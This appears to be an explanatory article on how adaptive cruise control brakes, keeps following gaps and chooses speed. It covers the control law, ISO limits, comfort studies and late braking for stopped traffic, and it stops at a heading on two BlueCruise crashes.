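# Braking, following gaps and speed choice in adaptive cruise control: why drivers find them uncomfortable or unsafe

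## How does adaptive cruise control decide when to brake and how fast to go?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a gap behind slower traffic. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, write that it first appeared in passenger cars in Japan in 1995 and that most models on the market now offer it. The driver remains responsible for the car while ACC is on. Many drivers find the braking too late or too harsh, the gap too long or too short, or the speed wrong for the road, so they press the brake or accelerator themselves. Knowing what the system measures, what it computes from those measurements and what its limits are helps explain these complaints.

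### The systems that control speed

Conventional cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and cannot detect traffic. ACC adds sensors and, in current cars, can also apply the brakes. The international standard, *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 15622, 2018), defines ACC as an enhancement of conventional cruise control that lets a car follow the vehicle in front at a suitable distance.

Partial automation combines ACC with automatic lane centring, under the driver's constant supervision. UNECE (2024), the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, treats such systems in its Regulation 171 as Level 2 on the SAE scale of driving automation and leaves responsibility with the driver. Lane centring handles the steering while ACC still controls braking and speed, so what follows applies to ACC both on its own and as part of partial automation.

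Some cars also have predictive speed control, which changes speed ahead of speed limits, curves and junctions. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that add satellite positioning and map data to the radar. A simpler version only changes the set speed, based on speed-limit information, with or without the driver's confirmation. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating organisation, calls this "intelligent ACC". The speed limit can come from a camera that reads road signs, and Volvo Cars' *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations* warns that this information may not always be accurate.

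Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate system that brakes hard only when a collision seems imminent, whether or not ACC is on. Its purpose, according to the Australian Government's (2021) rules for new cars, is to avoid rear-end collisions or make them less severe. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) compared the two systems by driving two recent cars at a stationary dummy car on a Dutch test track. In some runs ACC was on; in others the driver held the speed until AEB intervened. Under ACC, light braking of 2 m/s² began at widely varying moments, in a few runs with more than 3.6 seconds left before impact. AEB began later and went from light to hard braking almost at once, typically about a second after its warning sound.

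### The quantities

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 45 metres behind a lead vehicle doing 25 m/s, is closing the gap at 5 m/s.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap | distance ÷ own speed: 45 ÷ 30 | 1.5 s |
| Time to collision | distance ÷ closing speed: 45 ÷ 5 | 9 s |
| Required deceleration | closing speed squared ÷ (2 × distance): 25 ÷ 90 | 0.28 m/s² |
| Jerk | change in braking ÷ time it takes: from 0 to 3 m/s² in 1.5 s | 2 m/s³ |
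| g | acceleration of free fall, 9.81 m/s² | braking at 3.5 m/s² is 0.36 g |

The time gap does not depend on the lead vehicle's speed. If the lead vehicle had been travelling at only 10 m/s, the time gap would still be 1.5 seconds, but the time to collision would be 2.25 seconds and the required deceleration 4.4 m/s². Required deceleration increases with the square of the closing speed, so doubling the closing speed requires four times the deceleration over the same distance. This formula applies only if the lead vehicle keeps a constant speed. If it brakes, the car behind must brake harder.

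Passengers feel jerk as a lurch. *Development of a Connected and Automated Vehicle Longitudinal Control Model* (2020) uses 1 m/s³ as the limit for comfort and 2 m/s³ as the limit of what passengers accept, though how hard people like a car to brake also depends on many other factors.

### One control cycle

ACC repeats the same few steps many times a second. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026), a research controller replaced the factory ACC unit in a Mercedes-Benz and recomputed its commands 20 times a second.

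At the start of each cycle, adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the vehicles ahead and their speeds relative to the car. It does this with radar, often together with a camera, as Volvo Cars describes. It gets the car's own speed from the car's instruments.

Next the system has to choose the lead vehicle, since the sensors usually detect several vehicles. In a test from the first edition of the standard, ISO's *Transport information and control systems* (2002), two identical cars drive side by side, 3.5 metres apart, and the test car follows one of them. That car then speeds up to about 100 km/h. To pass the test, the test car must keep following it past the slower car in the next lane. Cut-ins are harder because the lead vehicle changes partway through the manoeuvre. In the manual for its X2, BMW (2021) tells drivers that the system does not detect a merging vehicle until it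 is completely in their lane.

The system then computes a target acceleration. When the road is clear, this is the acceleration that will bring the car to the set speed. When a lead vehicle is in range, the system also computes the acceleration that would keep the chosen time gap, and under the ISO rules it uses whichever gives the lower speed. The set speed is therefore a maximum, so a driver who sets 120 km/h behind a lorry doing 90 km/h will travel at 90 km/h.

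After the system computes a request to speed up or slow down, the controller trims it to fit fixed limits on acceleration, braking and jerk, then converts it into commands to the engine or motor and the brakes. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*, call the part that computes the request the planner and the part that carries it out the low-level controller. They could examine one such system, openpilot, because its code is public. Its planner sets a target speed without taking the limits into account, and its low-level controller moves towards that target only as fast as the limits permit.

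Adaptive cruise control takes time to respond. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, estimated delays between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds in seven cars of the 2018 model year. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a Swedish track experiment that found response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. The two studies probably report slightly different things, the first a delay in the sensor signals, inferred from a model, and the second the car's reaction time. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by ten metres during a two-second response.

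### The control law

The rule that turns the measurements into a wanted acceleration is the control law. The textbook version is short:

acceleration = k1 × (distance − standstill distance − h × own speed) + k2 × (lead speed − own speed)

h is the time gap the driver has chosen, and the standstill distance is the space the car should leave when both vehicles have stopped. The first bracket is the gap error, which is the actual distance minus the desired distance. The second bracket is the speed difference. The gains k1 and k2 set how strongly the car responds to each. If the car is too close to the lead vehicle, or faster than it, the corresponding term is negative and contributes to braking.

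The target distance grows with speed because the system multiplies the car's own speed by a constant time gap, h. Korbmacher and colleagues call this constant-time-gap rule the most common strategy in ACC. The alternative, a fixed distance at all speeds, fell out of favour in the 1990s because it lets small disturbances grow from car to car (a failure of string stability).

Manufacturers keep their controllers secret, so the textbook law only approximates the systems they sell. Gunter and colleagues fitted the law, with an added delay, to the seven cars after more than 1,200 miles of following tests. On test drives not used for the fitting, it reproduced the cars' speed with typical errors of 0.1 to 0.8 m/s. It reproduced distance less well, with errors from about 1 metre to 9.5 metres. The largest error was for a hybrid that braked readily but accelerated weakly, which a law with one set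 of gains cannot represent. The fit is good enough for reasoning about ordinary following, but less trustworthy for sudden manoeuvres.

Real controllers are also more elaborate. Openpilot's simpler planner uses the lead vehicle's speed, instead of the car's own, to compute the desired gap, and its gain changes with speed. Another Openpilot planner uses model predictive control. It simulates the next few seconds under many possible sequences of accelerations and picks the one that best trades off gap, speed and smoothness.

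For simplicity, the example below uses round numbers, with k1 set to 0.1 per second squared and k2 to 0.4 per second. This example and all later ones ignore the standstill distance. These gains are somewhat higher than those of the real cars, for which Gunter and colleagues found k1 between 0.012 and 0.071 and k2 between about 0.12 and 0.34.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s with h set to 1.5 seconds, 45 metres behind a lead vehicle that is also doing 30 m/s. Both brackets are zero, so the car holds its speed. The lead vehicle then drops to 27 m/s, instantly for simplicity. The gap error is still zero, but the speed difference is −3 m/s, so the law gives 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2 m/s², a mild braking of 0.12 g.

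Two seconds later the car has slowed to 28.2 m/s and the distance has fallen to 41.0 metres. The target distance at that speed is 42.3 metres, so the gap term contributes about −0.14 and the speed term −0.49, for a total of −0.62 m/s² (the figures are rounded). After nearly six seconds the speeds match, but the car is 39.3 metres behind, 1.2 metres short of the 40.5-metre target at 27 m/s. It therefore keeps slowing very slightly, to 26.8 m/s, and the gap widens again.

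The required deceleration at the start of this episode was only 0.1 m/s². The control law commanded twelve times as much because it is designed to restore the time gap, which takes more braking than avoiding contact. With the gains that Gunter and colleagues fitted, the first response would have been gentler, between 0.35 and 1.0 m/s².

### Limits on braking, jerk and time gap

ISO 15622 limits how hard ACC may brake. According to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre, 2019), the limit falls from 5 to 3.5 m/s² as speed rises, and the limit on acceleration falls from 4 to 2 m/s². *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level* gives the same braking limits, with 5 m/s² applying below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and 3.5 m/s² above 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its figures come from ISO 22179, an older standard that ISO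 merged into ISO 15622 in 2018.

*Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives the standard's limit on average jerk while braking as 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s and 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s. ACC therefore needs at least 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking it may use on a motorway.

ISO requires the shortest time-gap setting to be at least 0.8 seconds, and the driver to have at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds at speeds above 8 m/s. These limits apply to steady following. The gap may temporarily fall below the minimum, for example after a cut-in, provided the system then restores it. ISO does not require ACC to respond to stationary objects, although the two cars that Cellina and colleagues tested stopped for the dummy in nearly all ACC runs. A fourth edition of the standard is in preparation, and the public enquiry on the draft ran until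 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026).

Suppose a vehicle doing 20 m/s cuts in 30 metres ahead of a car doing 30 m/s, with h again at 1.5 seconds. The law gives 0.1 × (30 − 45) + 0.4 × (−10) = −5.5 m/s², but the limiter caps braking at 3.5 m/s². This is still enough to avoid a collision, which requires only 1.7 m/s². In the earlier case of a lead vehicle doing 10 m/s at a distance of 45 metres, the car needs 4.4 m/s². ACC may not supply that much at motorway speed, so the driver (or, failing that, AEB) has to provide the remaining braking.

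Volvo Cars' *Adaptive Cruise Control and collision warning* says the system can use about 40% of the car's braking capacity. If full braking on a dry road is around 9 m/s², that is 3.6 m/s², close to the ISO figure. If more braking is needed and the driver has not braked, the car warns them with a light and a sound, but Volvo tells drivers never to wait for the warning.

ACC brakes less hard than the car can, partly because of the system's purpose. ISO describes ACC as a means of relieving the driver's workload. Zhou and colleagues found that a Tesla, a Honda and a Toyota had lower braking caps at higher speeds, and they suspect that the reason is comfort.

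Mistakes matter at least as much, because sensors sometimes report an obstacle that is not there, and full braking on a motorway for no reason risks a collision from behind. As *Vision Zero* (2019) explains, engineers tune AEB so that it almost never brakes falsely, which means it misses more real dangers. ACC cannot work that way because it has to respond continuously to ordinary traffic, on weaker evidence. Its errors therefore need to be mild enough for the driver to correct.

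Zhou and colleagues argue that a car that cannot brake as hard as the one in front ends up too close to it and may even hit it. They also think the ISO cap's lower limit at high speed needs a better justification. The objection seems sound when the lead vehicle brakes hard and the driver behind is inattentive. AEB covers part of that case, and the boundary between ACC and AEB may be becoming less distinct. In the ACC runs of Cellina and colleagues, some braking exceeded 5 m/s² around one second before impact, which is harder than the ISO cap allows at any speed. The tests treated each car's assistance systems as a whole, so some of that braking may have come from AEB.

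### What the pedals do

Pressing the brake pedal normally cancels ACC. The 2002 edition of the standard requires ACC to switch off at least whenever the driver brakes harder than the system is braking. The system then goes into stand-by, and the car does not return to the set speed until the driver reactivates ACC with a button or lever.

The accelerator overrides ACC without cancelling it. While the driver presses the pedal, the car goes faster than ACC would have chosen, and in most cars ACC does not brake. When the driver releases the pedal, ACC resumes control, starting from the current speed and gap. Suppose the driver has used the pedal to close the gap to a lead vehicle from 45 to 35 metres, and both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s when the driver releases it. With h at 1.5 seconds, the law gives 0.1 × (35 − 45) = −1.0 m/s², so the car starts to brake even though the lead vehicle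 has not slowed down.

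## When do drivers want the car to brake, and how hard?

Adaptive cruise control measures distance and closing speed, but the driver has to judge both by eye and also feels the braking. A manoeuvre that leaves plenty of room can therefore still alarm the driver.

### How people judge closing

As a car closes on the one ahead, the image of the lead vehicle grows on the driver's retina, an effect researchers call looming. Looming is usually measured as the rate at which the image's angular width increases divided by its current angular width, as described in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). At a steady closing speed, this ratio equals one divided by the time to collision, so drivers can in principle sense how soon they would hit the vehicle ahead without knowing its distance or speed.

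A car 1.8 metres wide and 45 metres ahead has an image 0.040 radians (2.3 degrees) wide. If the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the image widens by 0.0044 radians per second. Dividing that rate by the image's width gives 0.11 per second, the inverse of a time to collision of 9 seconds. At 90 metres and the same closing speed, the image is half as wide but widens only a quarter as fast. Drivers therefore find it hard to see from far away that the gap is closing, and then it becomes obvious quite suddenly.

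In a Virginia Tech master's thesis, *Measurement of Driver Preferences and Intervention Responses*, McLaughlin (1998) cites older findings that a gap must change by 10 to 20% before drivers notice, and describes braking tests from 1981 on a dark runway. Drivers who had to stop at a single lamp always overshot it. With two lamps some distance apart, they stopped normally, and they began to brake when the direction of the second lamp changed faster than 0.003 radians per second.

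A fixed threshold of that kind is probably too simple for traffic. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications on models in which a road user gathers evidence over time and acts when the total reaches a boundary. The basic equation is:

change in evidence = v × dt + σ × dW

v is the strength of the evidence at that moment (looming, in most of the braking models), dt is a short time step and σ × dW is random noise. Strong looming fills the total quickly and faint looming fills it slowly, so drivers do not all brake at one particular time to collision. In several comparisons this account predicted the moment of response better than a fixed delay or a fixed threshold did. The evidence has weak points. An early version of the model braked too soon behind stationary vehicles, and 23 of the 28 publications share at least one author with the review.

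*Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) suggests that drivers respond mainly to looming in urgent braking and to relative speed in routine following, which would explain why earlier results conflict. *NOVA* (2026), a search for formulas that fit large-scale traffic data, found a looming signal in both car-following and lane changes, but including it improved the car-following fit only slightly.

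Brake lights can alert drivers before the gap has visibly changed, but they show only that the lead driver is braking, not how hard. Among the studies that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, one from 2018 found that brake lights affected when drivers braked, while another from 2023 found no measurable contribution from them.

### Why drivers ease off early

Drivers also look past the lead vehicle. If brake lights come on three cars ahead, a driver can lift off the accelerator before the lead vehicle slows. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Nonlocal Flow Modeling of Connected Automated Vehicles* (2025) treats this as ordinary human behaviour, but notes that recorded traffic is weak evidence for it because the recordings do not show whether a lorry or fog blocked a driver's view.

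Drivers also plan for things that have not happened yet. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, argues that they project how the lead vehicle might brake and prepare their own braking accordingly. Part of Jin's model is the distance a driver needs to stop comfortably:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × comfortable braking)

A driver travelling at 30 m/s who wants to stop gently behind a stationary queue has to start responding about 255 metres away. The car covers 30 metres during a one-second reaction time and another 225 metres while braking at a comfortable 2 m/s².

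Even when the lead vehicle is moving, drivers can brake more gently if they start earlier. If the gap is closing at 6.7 m/s (15 mph), avoiding contact takes 0.05 g of braking from 45 metres and half that from 90 metres. Easing off the accelerator early probably also compensates for drivers' poor eyesight at long range. It gives a driver who cannot yet tell how fast the gap is closing time to find out, and the driver can undo the effect by pressing the accelerator again.

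Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, recorded a professional chauffeur over an hour and a half of driving. The chauffeur gradually released the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and only then braked. Ordinary drivers also brake gently, at least on motorways. McLaughlin cites a field study in which drivers on US freeways rarely braked harder than 0.1 g.

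### McLaughlin's road experiment

McLaughlin studied how drivers want ACC to slow down behind a slower car. Twenty Ford employees, ten men and ten women, drove a 1994 Ford Taurus with a prototype system on a motorway in Michigan. Half were aged 21 to 30 and half 40 to 50, and none had driven a car with ACC before. In each run, their ACC was set to 70 mph (113 km/h) and they approached a second test car that held 55 mph (89 km/h).

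The prototype slowed the car in one of five ways, which differed in peak braking and in how far the car was behind the lead car when it reached that peak. Each driver experienced every version twice and rated it aloud on nine scales. The table gives the median ratings on three of them, converted to run from −3 to +3. The last column gives the calculated distance the car would need to lose the whole 15 mph speed difference if it held its peak braking throughout.

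| Peak braking | Distance at the peak | Comfort | Safety | Timing (+ early, − late) | Distance to shed 15 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 g | 300 ft (91 m) | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.7 | 38 m |
| 0.10 g | 190 ft (58 m) | +1.95 | +1.6 | −0.1 | 23 m |
| 0.20 g | 250 ft (76 m) | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 11 m |
| 0.21 g | 200 ft (61 m) | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.9 | 11 m |
| 0.29 g | 175 ft (53 m) | −2.05 | −1.5 | −1.8 | 8 m |

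Ten drivers liked the 0.06 g version best and seven the 0.10 g version, a difference too small to show which is preferred overall. Two others tied them for best. Before trying ACC, the drivers made the same approach without it. Their peak braking ranged from 0.04 to 0.14 g, with a median of 0.06 g, and only six used the brake pedal. As a group, they preferred braking about as gentle as their own, but a driver's own braking did not predict which version they preferred.

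Older drivers rated the versions worse overall than younger drivers did. Men rated the braking as harder and jerkier than women did, while women rated it as later. McLaughlin also presented another version near the start and again at the end, and drivers' ratings of it did not change significantly.

### Felt and physical margins

Drivers rated the 0.29 g version clearly unsafe. It braked late but still left ample room. If the car still had all its extra speed when it was 53 metres behind the lead car, braking at 0.29 g would have used 8 of those metres and left 45, a time gap of 1.8 seconds at 55 mph. Braking at 0.04 g would have been enough to avoid contact. By the same calculation, the 0.10 g version left only 35 metres, the least of the five versions, yet drivers rated it safe.

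So the felt margin, meaning how much room and control drivers believed they had left, did not match the physical margin. A possible reason is that drivers seem to have judged safety largely by how the braking felt and whether they would have braked the same way. In McLaughlin's statistical analysis, ratings of safety, comfort and similarity to the driver's own braking rose and fell together, while ratings of timing formed a separate group.

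Late braking alone does not explain the poor ratings, because when drivers slowed by hand, their median peak deceleration came 164 feet (50 metres) behind the lead car, closer than in any of the automatic versions. But that peak was gentle, and the drivers knew they had the approach under control. With ACC, a driver who sees the gap closing doesn't know this until the car starts to slow. At the same closing speed, the lead car's image would grow almost three times as fast at 53 metres as at 91 metres. Late, hard braking involves both sources of discomfort that *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes from earlier research: unwanted body movement, such as sharp braking, and a perceived outside risk, such as being too close to the car ahead.

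The experiment does not show exactly how much braking strength and distance each contributed, because they varied together. However, the 0.20 g and 0.21 g versions were almost equally strong, though the second peaked 50 feet closer to the lead car. Drivers rated its braking as later, but their comfort and safety ratings for the two versions did not differ significantly. This suggests that strength mattered more than distance, at least within that range. McLaughlin sensibly recommends braking of about 0.06 g that peaks 200 to 250 feet behind the lead car, but none of the five versions provided that combination.

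Another reason for caution is that all twenty participants worked for one carmaker, and eight of them were engineers. They tried only one pair of speeds, behind a car they knew was part of the test. Their preference for gentle braking was strong enough that it probably holds more widely, but the exact distances may not.

### When the car brakes too little

Near the end of the session, McLaughlin added a run in which the prototype braked too weakly, at about 0.05 g, and gave the drivers no warning of it. In the run that McLaughlin plots in detail, the automatic braking peaked when the car was 42 metres behind the lead car and closing at 7.3 m/s. Avoiding contact from there required 0.065 g, so the driver had to intervene.

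Nineteen runs gave usable data. The drivers' feet had been resting anywhere from directly below the brake pedal to 42 centimetres away. Drivers first moved a foot towards the pedal when the time to collision was between 21.1 and 4.0 seconds, with a median of 7.4. Thirteen did so before ACC had started to brake. Fifteen then held the foot over the brake for a while. Seventeen eventually pressed it, when the time to collision was between 6.1 and 3.7 seconds, and the other two never braked. One of the seventeen also steered into the next lane.

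Drivers first moved a foot at widely different times, although they all faced roughly the same situation. A system that started to slow at 8 seconds would have been late for the most cautious drivers and early for the most relaxed. The older group braked later than the younger group, at 4.1 seconds on average compared with 4.8. McLaughlin could not tell whether the older drivers reacted more slowly or trusted the system more.

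The automatic braking in this run was about as gentle as in the version that drivers liked best. It failed because braking that gently needed more distance than was left when it started. Drivers who stepped in then braked at 0.16 to 0.32 g (mean 0.24 g), which is harder than the 0.21 g they had found slightly uncomfortable when the system did it. The two drivers who never braked may have felt safer than they were because the approach was smooth.

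### Comfort limits for braking and jerk

Later research mostly puts the upper end of comfortable braking at 1 to 1.5 m/s² (0.10 to 0.15 g). This agrees well with the ratings from McLaughlin's drivers, who liked 0.10 g and were neutral about 0.20 g. However, much of the later research concerns driverless cars, so the people rating the braking were effectively passengers, even when they sat in the driver's seat.

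Horn and colleagues tested 36 people in an automated Volkswagen Golf on a German test track. The car slowed for curves, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign, with no other traffic. One braking profile built up in a single step to 1.0 m/s². The other two imitated the chauffeur's braking: they built up to 0.5 m/s², held that level for two seconds, then rose to either 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². Participants rated all three as comfortable. The gentler two-step profile was the most common favourite, though at the stop sign participants seemed to prefer the single step.

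Earlier studies cited by Horn and colleagues found that people responded well to peak decelerations of between 0.5 and 1.3 m/s². In a 2016 track test, however, participants found a braking profile modelled on human driving, which peaked at 0.81 m/s², less pleasant than a simpler one that peaked at 1.35 m/s². They also thought that the human-like profile started too soon. The test could not separate the effect of the profile's shape from that of its peak, but it suggests that very early, drawn-out braking can also annoy people. This fits the "slightly early" rating that McLaughlin's drivers gave the gentlest version.

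The findings on jerk are less consistent. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes its comfort limit of 0.9 m/s³ from an earlier investigation. People start to notice jerk at about 0.53 m/s³, according to a study that Horn and colleagues cite. A 1976 survey of public transport set a much higher threshold, classing only jerk above 2.94 m/s³ as unlikely to be acceptable.

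de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, obtained a result that seems to contradict the stricter limits. They seated 23 people in a moving simulator, with their eyes closed, and gave each of them 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³. Discomfort rose with acceleration, as expected, but participants rated pushes with higher jerk as more comfortable.

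The likely explanation is that, for the same peak acceleration, a push with higher jerk is over sooner. In another simulator study, which Horn and colleagues describe, passengers disliked a rapid build-up of braking that lasted two seconds. A brief jolt may therefore bother people less than a long surge. If so, a single jerk limit leaves out an important factor, the duration of the push. The participants with closed eyes also had no traffic to worry about, so their ratings concern only how the motion felt. Sudden braking on a motorway may alarm a driver for other reasons.

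All these braking values are far below the 3.5 m/s² that ISO allows ACC at motorway speed. de Winkel and colleagues point out that the older ISO 22179 gives no empirical grounds for this limit. They also cite a large study of everyday driving in which 99% of acceleration events stayed below 2.85 m/s². Most drivers therefore rarely brake as hard as ACC does at its limit.

Tolerance also depends on the person and on whether the car is braking or accelerating. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, 2026) uses separate limits for public transport, normal driving and aggressive driving, with the tightest for public transport and the loosest for aggressive driving. The limits for normal and aggressive driving allow stronger braking than acceleration because people tolerate stronger braking.

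Comfortable braking requires distance. To slow from 30 m/s to match a lead vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, a car needs 200 metres of closing distance if it brakes at 1 m/s², or 57 metres if it brakes at 3.5 m/s². If ACC begins to respond only at 100 metres, it has to average at least 2 m/s². Smoother control can make the braking start more gradually, but it cannot keep the whole manoeuvre within the comfort limits.

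### Drivers, passengers and motion sickness

People who brake for themselves know when the braking will start and can brace for it, but passengers often cannot. A driver using ACC is somewhere in between, watching the road but not choosing when the car brakes. This is a reason to take the passenger studies seriously for ACC, although an attentive driver can see most of the braking coming.

Posture also matters. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* compares pairs of passengers who disagreed about the same braking. The bodies of those who reported discomfort decelerated harder and pitched forward faster. Horn and colleagues found that looking away to do a visual task did not change participants' comfort ratings, although they felt the car's movements less strongly while doing it.

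Motion sickness builds up over repeated movements, unlike the discomfort of a single stop. *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* attributes it mainly to a mismatch between the motion people expect and the motion they get, and describes passengers as much more prone to it than drivers. In an online survey of 4,479 people in five countries, cited in *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios*, 46% had experienced motion sickness in the previous five years.

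Motion sickness depends most on how slowly the motion repeats. The review *Moving in a Moving World* identifies horizontal oscillations below 0.5 Hz, fore-and-aft and sideways, as the main cause in road vehicles. *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework* puts the greatest sensitivity below 0.2 Hz, where one cycle lasts more than five seconds. The range also seems to have a lower limit, since *Changes in Electroencephalography Activity of Sensory Areas Linked to Car Sickness* singles out oscillations between 0.1 and 0.5 Hz.

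In ordinary driving, cars mostly speed up and slow down less often than that. On-road measurements in *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* showed that the fore-and-aft accelerations of manual driving peak sharply between 0.01 and 0.04 Hz, or one cycle every 25 to 100 seconds. An ACC system that brakes and speeds up again every five to ten seconds in dense traffic would add motion at 0.1 to 0.2 Hz, which is within the range that can cause motion sickness. The repeated braking could make someone ill even if each braking stayed below 1 m/s², which is comfortable on its own.

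Passengers are probably most at risk of motion sickness. When Horn and colleagues asked their 36 participants how quickly they usually feel sick while reading or using a phone as a passenger, eleven reported symptoms after 15 minutes of stop-and-go traffic. A driver supervising ACC has to watch the road, which should offer some protection, and may not notice that the car's small corrections are making a back-seat passenger unwell.

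## Why does the car brake late, or too hard, for traffic the driver has already seen?

On a straight motorway, a driver can often see a stopped queue several hundred metres ahead and lift off the accelerator straight away. ACC usually starts to slow later, so it has to brake harder. The delay comes from the sensors, the manufacturer's rules about which detections to trust, and the control law. When another vehicle cuts in, ACC may also brake much harder than it needs to.

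### A stopped queue at 30 m/s

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 225 metres to stop if it brakes at a steady 2 m/s², which is firmer than most people find comfortable. At 3.5 m/s², the hardest braking ISO allows ACC at that speed, it needs about 129 metres, plus roughly 20 metres because the jerk limit makes the braking build up gradually. If ACC confirms a stationary queue only when it is 100 metres away, the car must brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time. If it were limited to 3.5 m/s², it would still be doing at least 14 m/s (51 km/h) when it reached the queue, unless the driver or AEB intervened.

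ACC cannot respond to a vehicle until it comes within sensor range. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026, report HIR-26-02), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the sensor log of a Ford, which shows "no vehicle" unless the sensors detect one within 150 metres. Stopping from 30 m/s in that distance requires a deceleration of 3 m/s², even if the car starts braking at once. Darkness can make detection harder because the camera needs light.

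The system then has to confirm what it has detected. A single radar reflection might come from a road sign, so the software combines radar and camera data and rates its confidence that the object is a real hazard. On Ford's scale from 0 to 5, AEB requires a 5. Ford's ACC also waits until the sensors have identified a hazard, though NTSB gives no score for it. If confirmation takes 1.7 seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s that first detects a queue at 150 metres will be about 100 metres from it when the hazard is confirmed.

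Better sensors would not remove the whole delay, because the textbook control law also reacts late to distant stationary traffic. With the illustrative gains from earlier (k1 = 0.1, k2 = 0.4) and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, it gives:

acceleration = 0.1 × (distance − 45) − 0.4 × 30

At 225 metres the result is positive because the gap exceeds the target by enough to outweigh the speed difference, so the car holds its set speed. The controller starts braking only below 165 metres, and the braking would then peak at about 3.8 m/s², slightly above the ISO cap. A driver who wanted to stop at 2 m/s² would have started braking 60 metres earlier. Manufacturers can program a separate response to stopped traffic, but a controller that mainly regulates the following gap will tend to brake late and then hard.

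### Why some systems ignore stationary vehicles

Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also detects bridges, signs and barriers. A stopped vehicle and an overpass both approach a moving car at the car's own speed, so the system cannot tell them apart by speed alone. The risk of selecting the wrong object also grows with distance, and at high speed the system must select from further away.

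Ford dealt with this problem by restricting its ACC. According to the NTSB, above 65 mph (105 km/h) the system does not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one its sensors have never registered as moving. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the threshold at 62 mph (100 km/h). Ford told investigators that it wanted to avoid false braking, the opposite error. At 67 mph, the car in the example above would be over both thresholds, so Ford's ACC would not brake for the queue.

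The restriction applies only to vehicles the sensors have never registered as moving. ACC can therefore stop behind a lead vehicle that slows and joins the back of a queue, because the sensors have already tracked it in motion. But if the lane ahead is empty up to the last stopped car, ACC does not respond to that car. A driver who has often seen the system stop behind queues could easily conclude that it stops for all of them. The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not mention the speed threshold.

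Owners' complaints fit this explanation. NHTSA collected 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents involving Ford and Lincoln models with partial automation. It identified a trend of drivers alleging that ACC had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow-moving vehicle ahead. The drivers often described the lack of braking as unexpected and said that they, or the car's emergency system, had to brake harshly. NHTSA does not say how many of the reports fit this pattern, and a complaint alone cannot show whether the cause was the speed threshold, poor light or something else.

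Ford says it weighs false detections in a way consistent with the rest of the industry, but the cutoff may still differ between cars. The cars that Cellina and colleagues tested usually stopped for a stationary dummy, and Euro NCAP now tests ACC against stationary vehicles at up to 130 km/h.

### Curves and hidden traffic

Even a moving lead vehicle can be hard for the system to track through a curve. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a vehicle 100 metres ahead in the same lane is about 5 metres to the side of the car's straight-ahead line, which is more than the width of a lane. The system therefore has to predict the car's path, for example from the car's rate of turn and the lane markings.

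Predictions are least reliable where the road starts or stops bending. The lead vehicle may already be turning while the car behind is still going straight. If the system drops the lead vehicle, the car may speed up towards its set speed and then brake hard when the lead vehicle reappears. If the system instead selects a vehicle in the next lane, the car may brake for traffic the driver knows is out of the way. Ford's ACC may also fail to slow for a stationary vehicle during a sudden lane change, depending on the distance, the car's speed and how fast the car is turning.

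The lead vehicle can also hide what is in front of it. Suppose a car follows 45 metres behind a van at 30 m/s, and the van swerves around a stopped vehicle when it is 30 metres away. The stopped vehicle is then 75 metres from the following car, which would have to brake at 6 m/s² to avoid it. A driver who could see past the van might have eased off earlier, but an ACC system that responds only to the vehicle directly ahead cannot react to the stopped vehicle until the van moves out of the way.

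Test engineers call it a cut-out when the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals another vehicle. In Euro NCAP's version, the hidden vehicle is revealed when the time to collision is two or three seconds, but according to the NTSB, that vehicle is moving and the test car travels at no more than 90 km/h. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how the system will respond to a stopped car at motorway speed.

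### The two BlueCruise crashes

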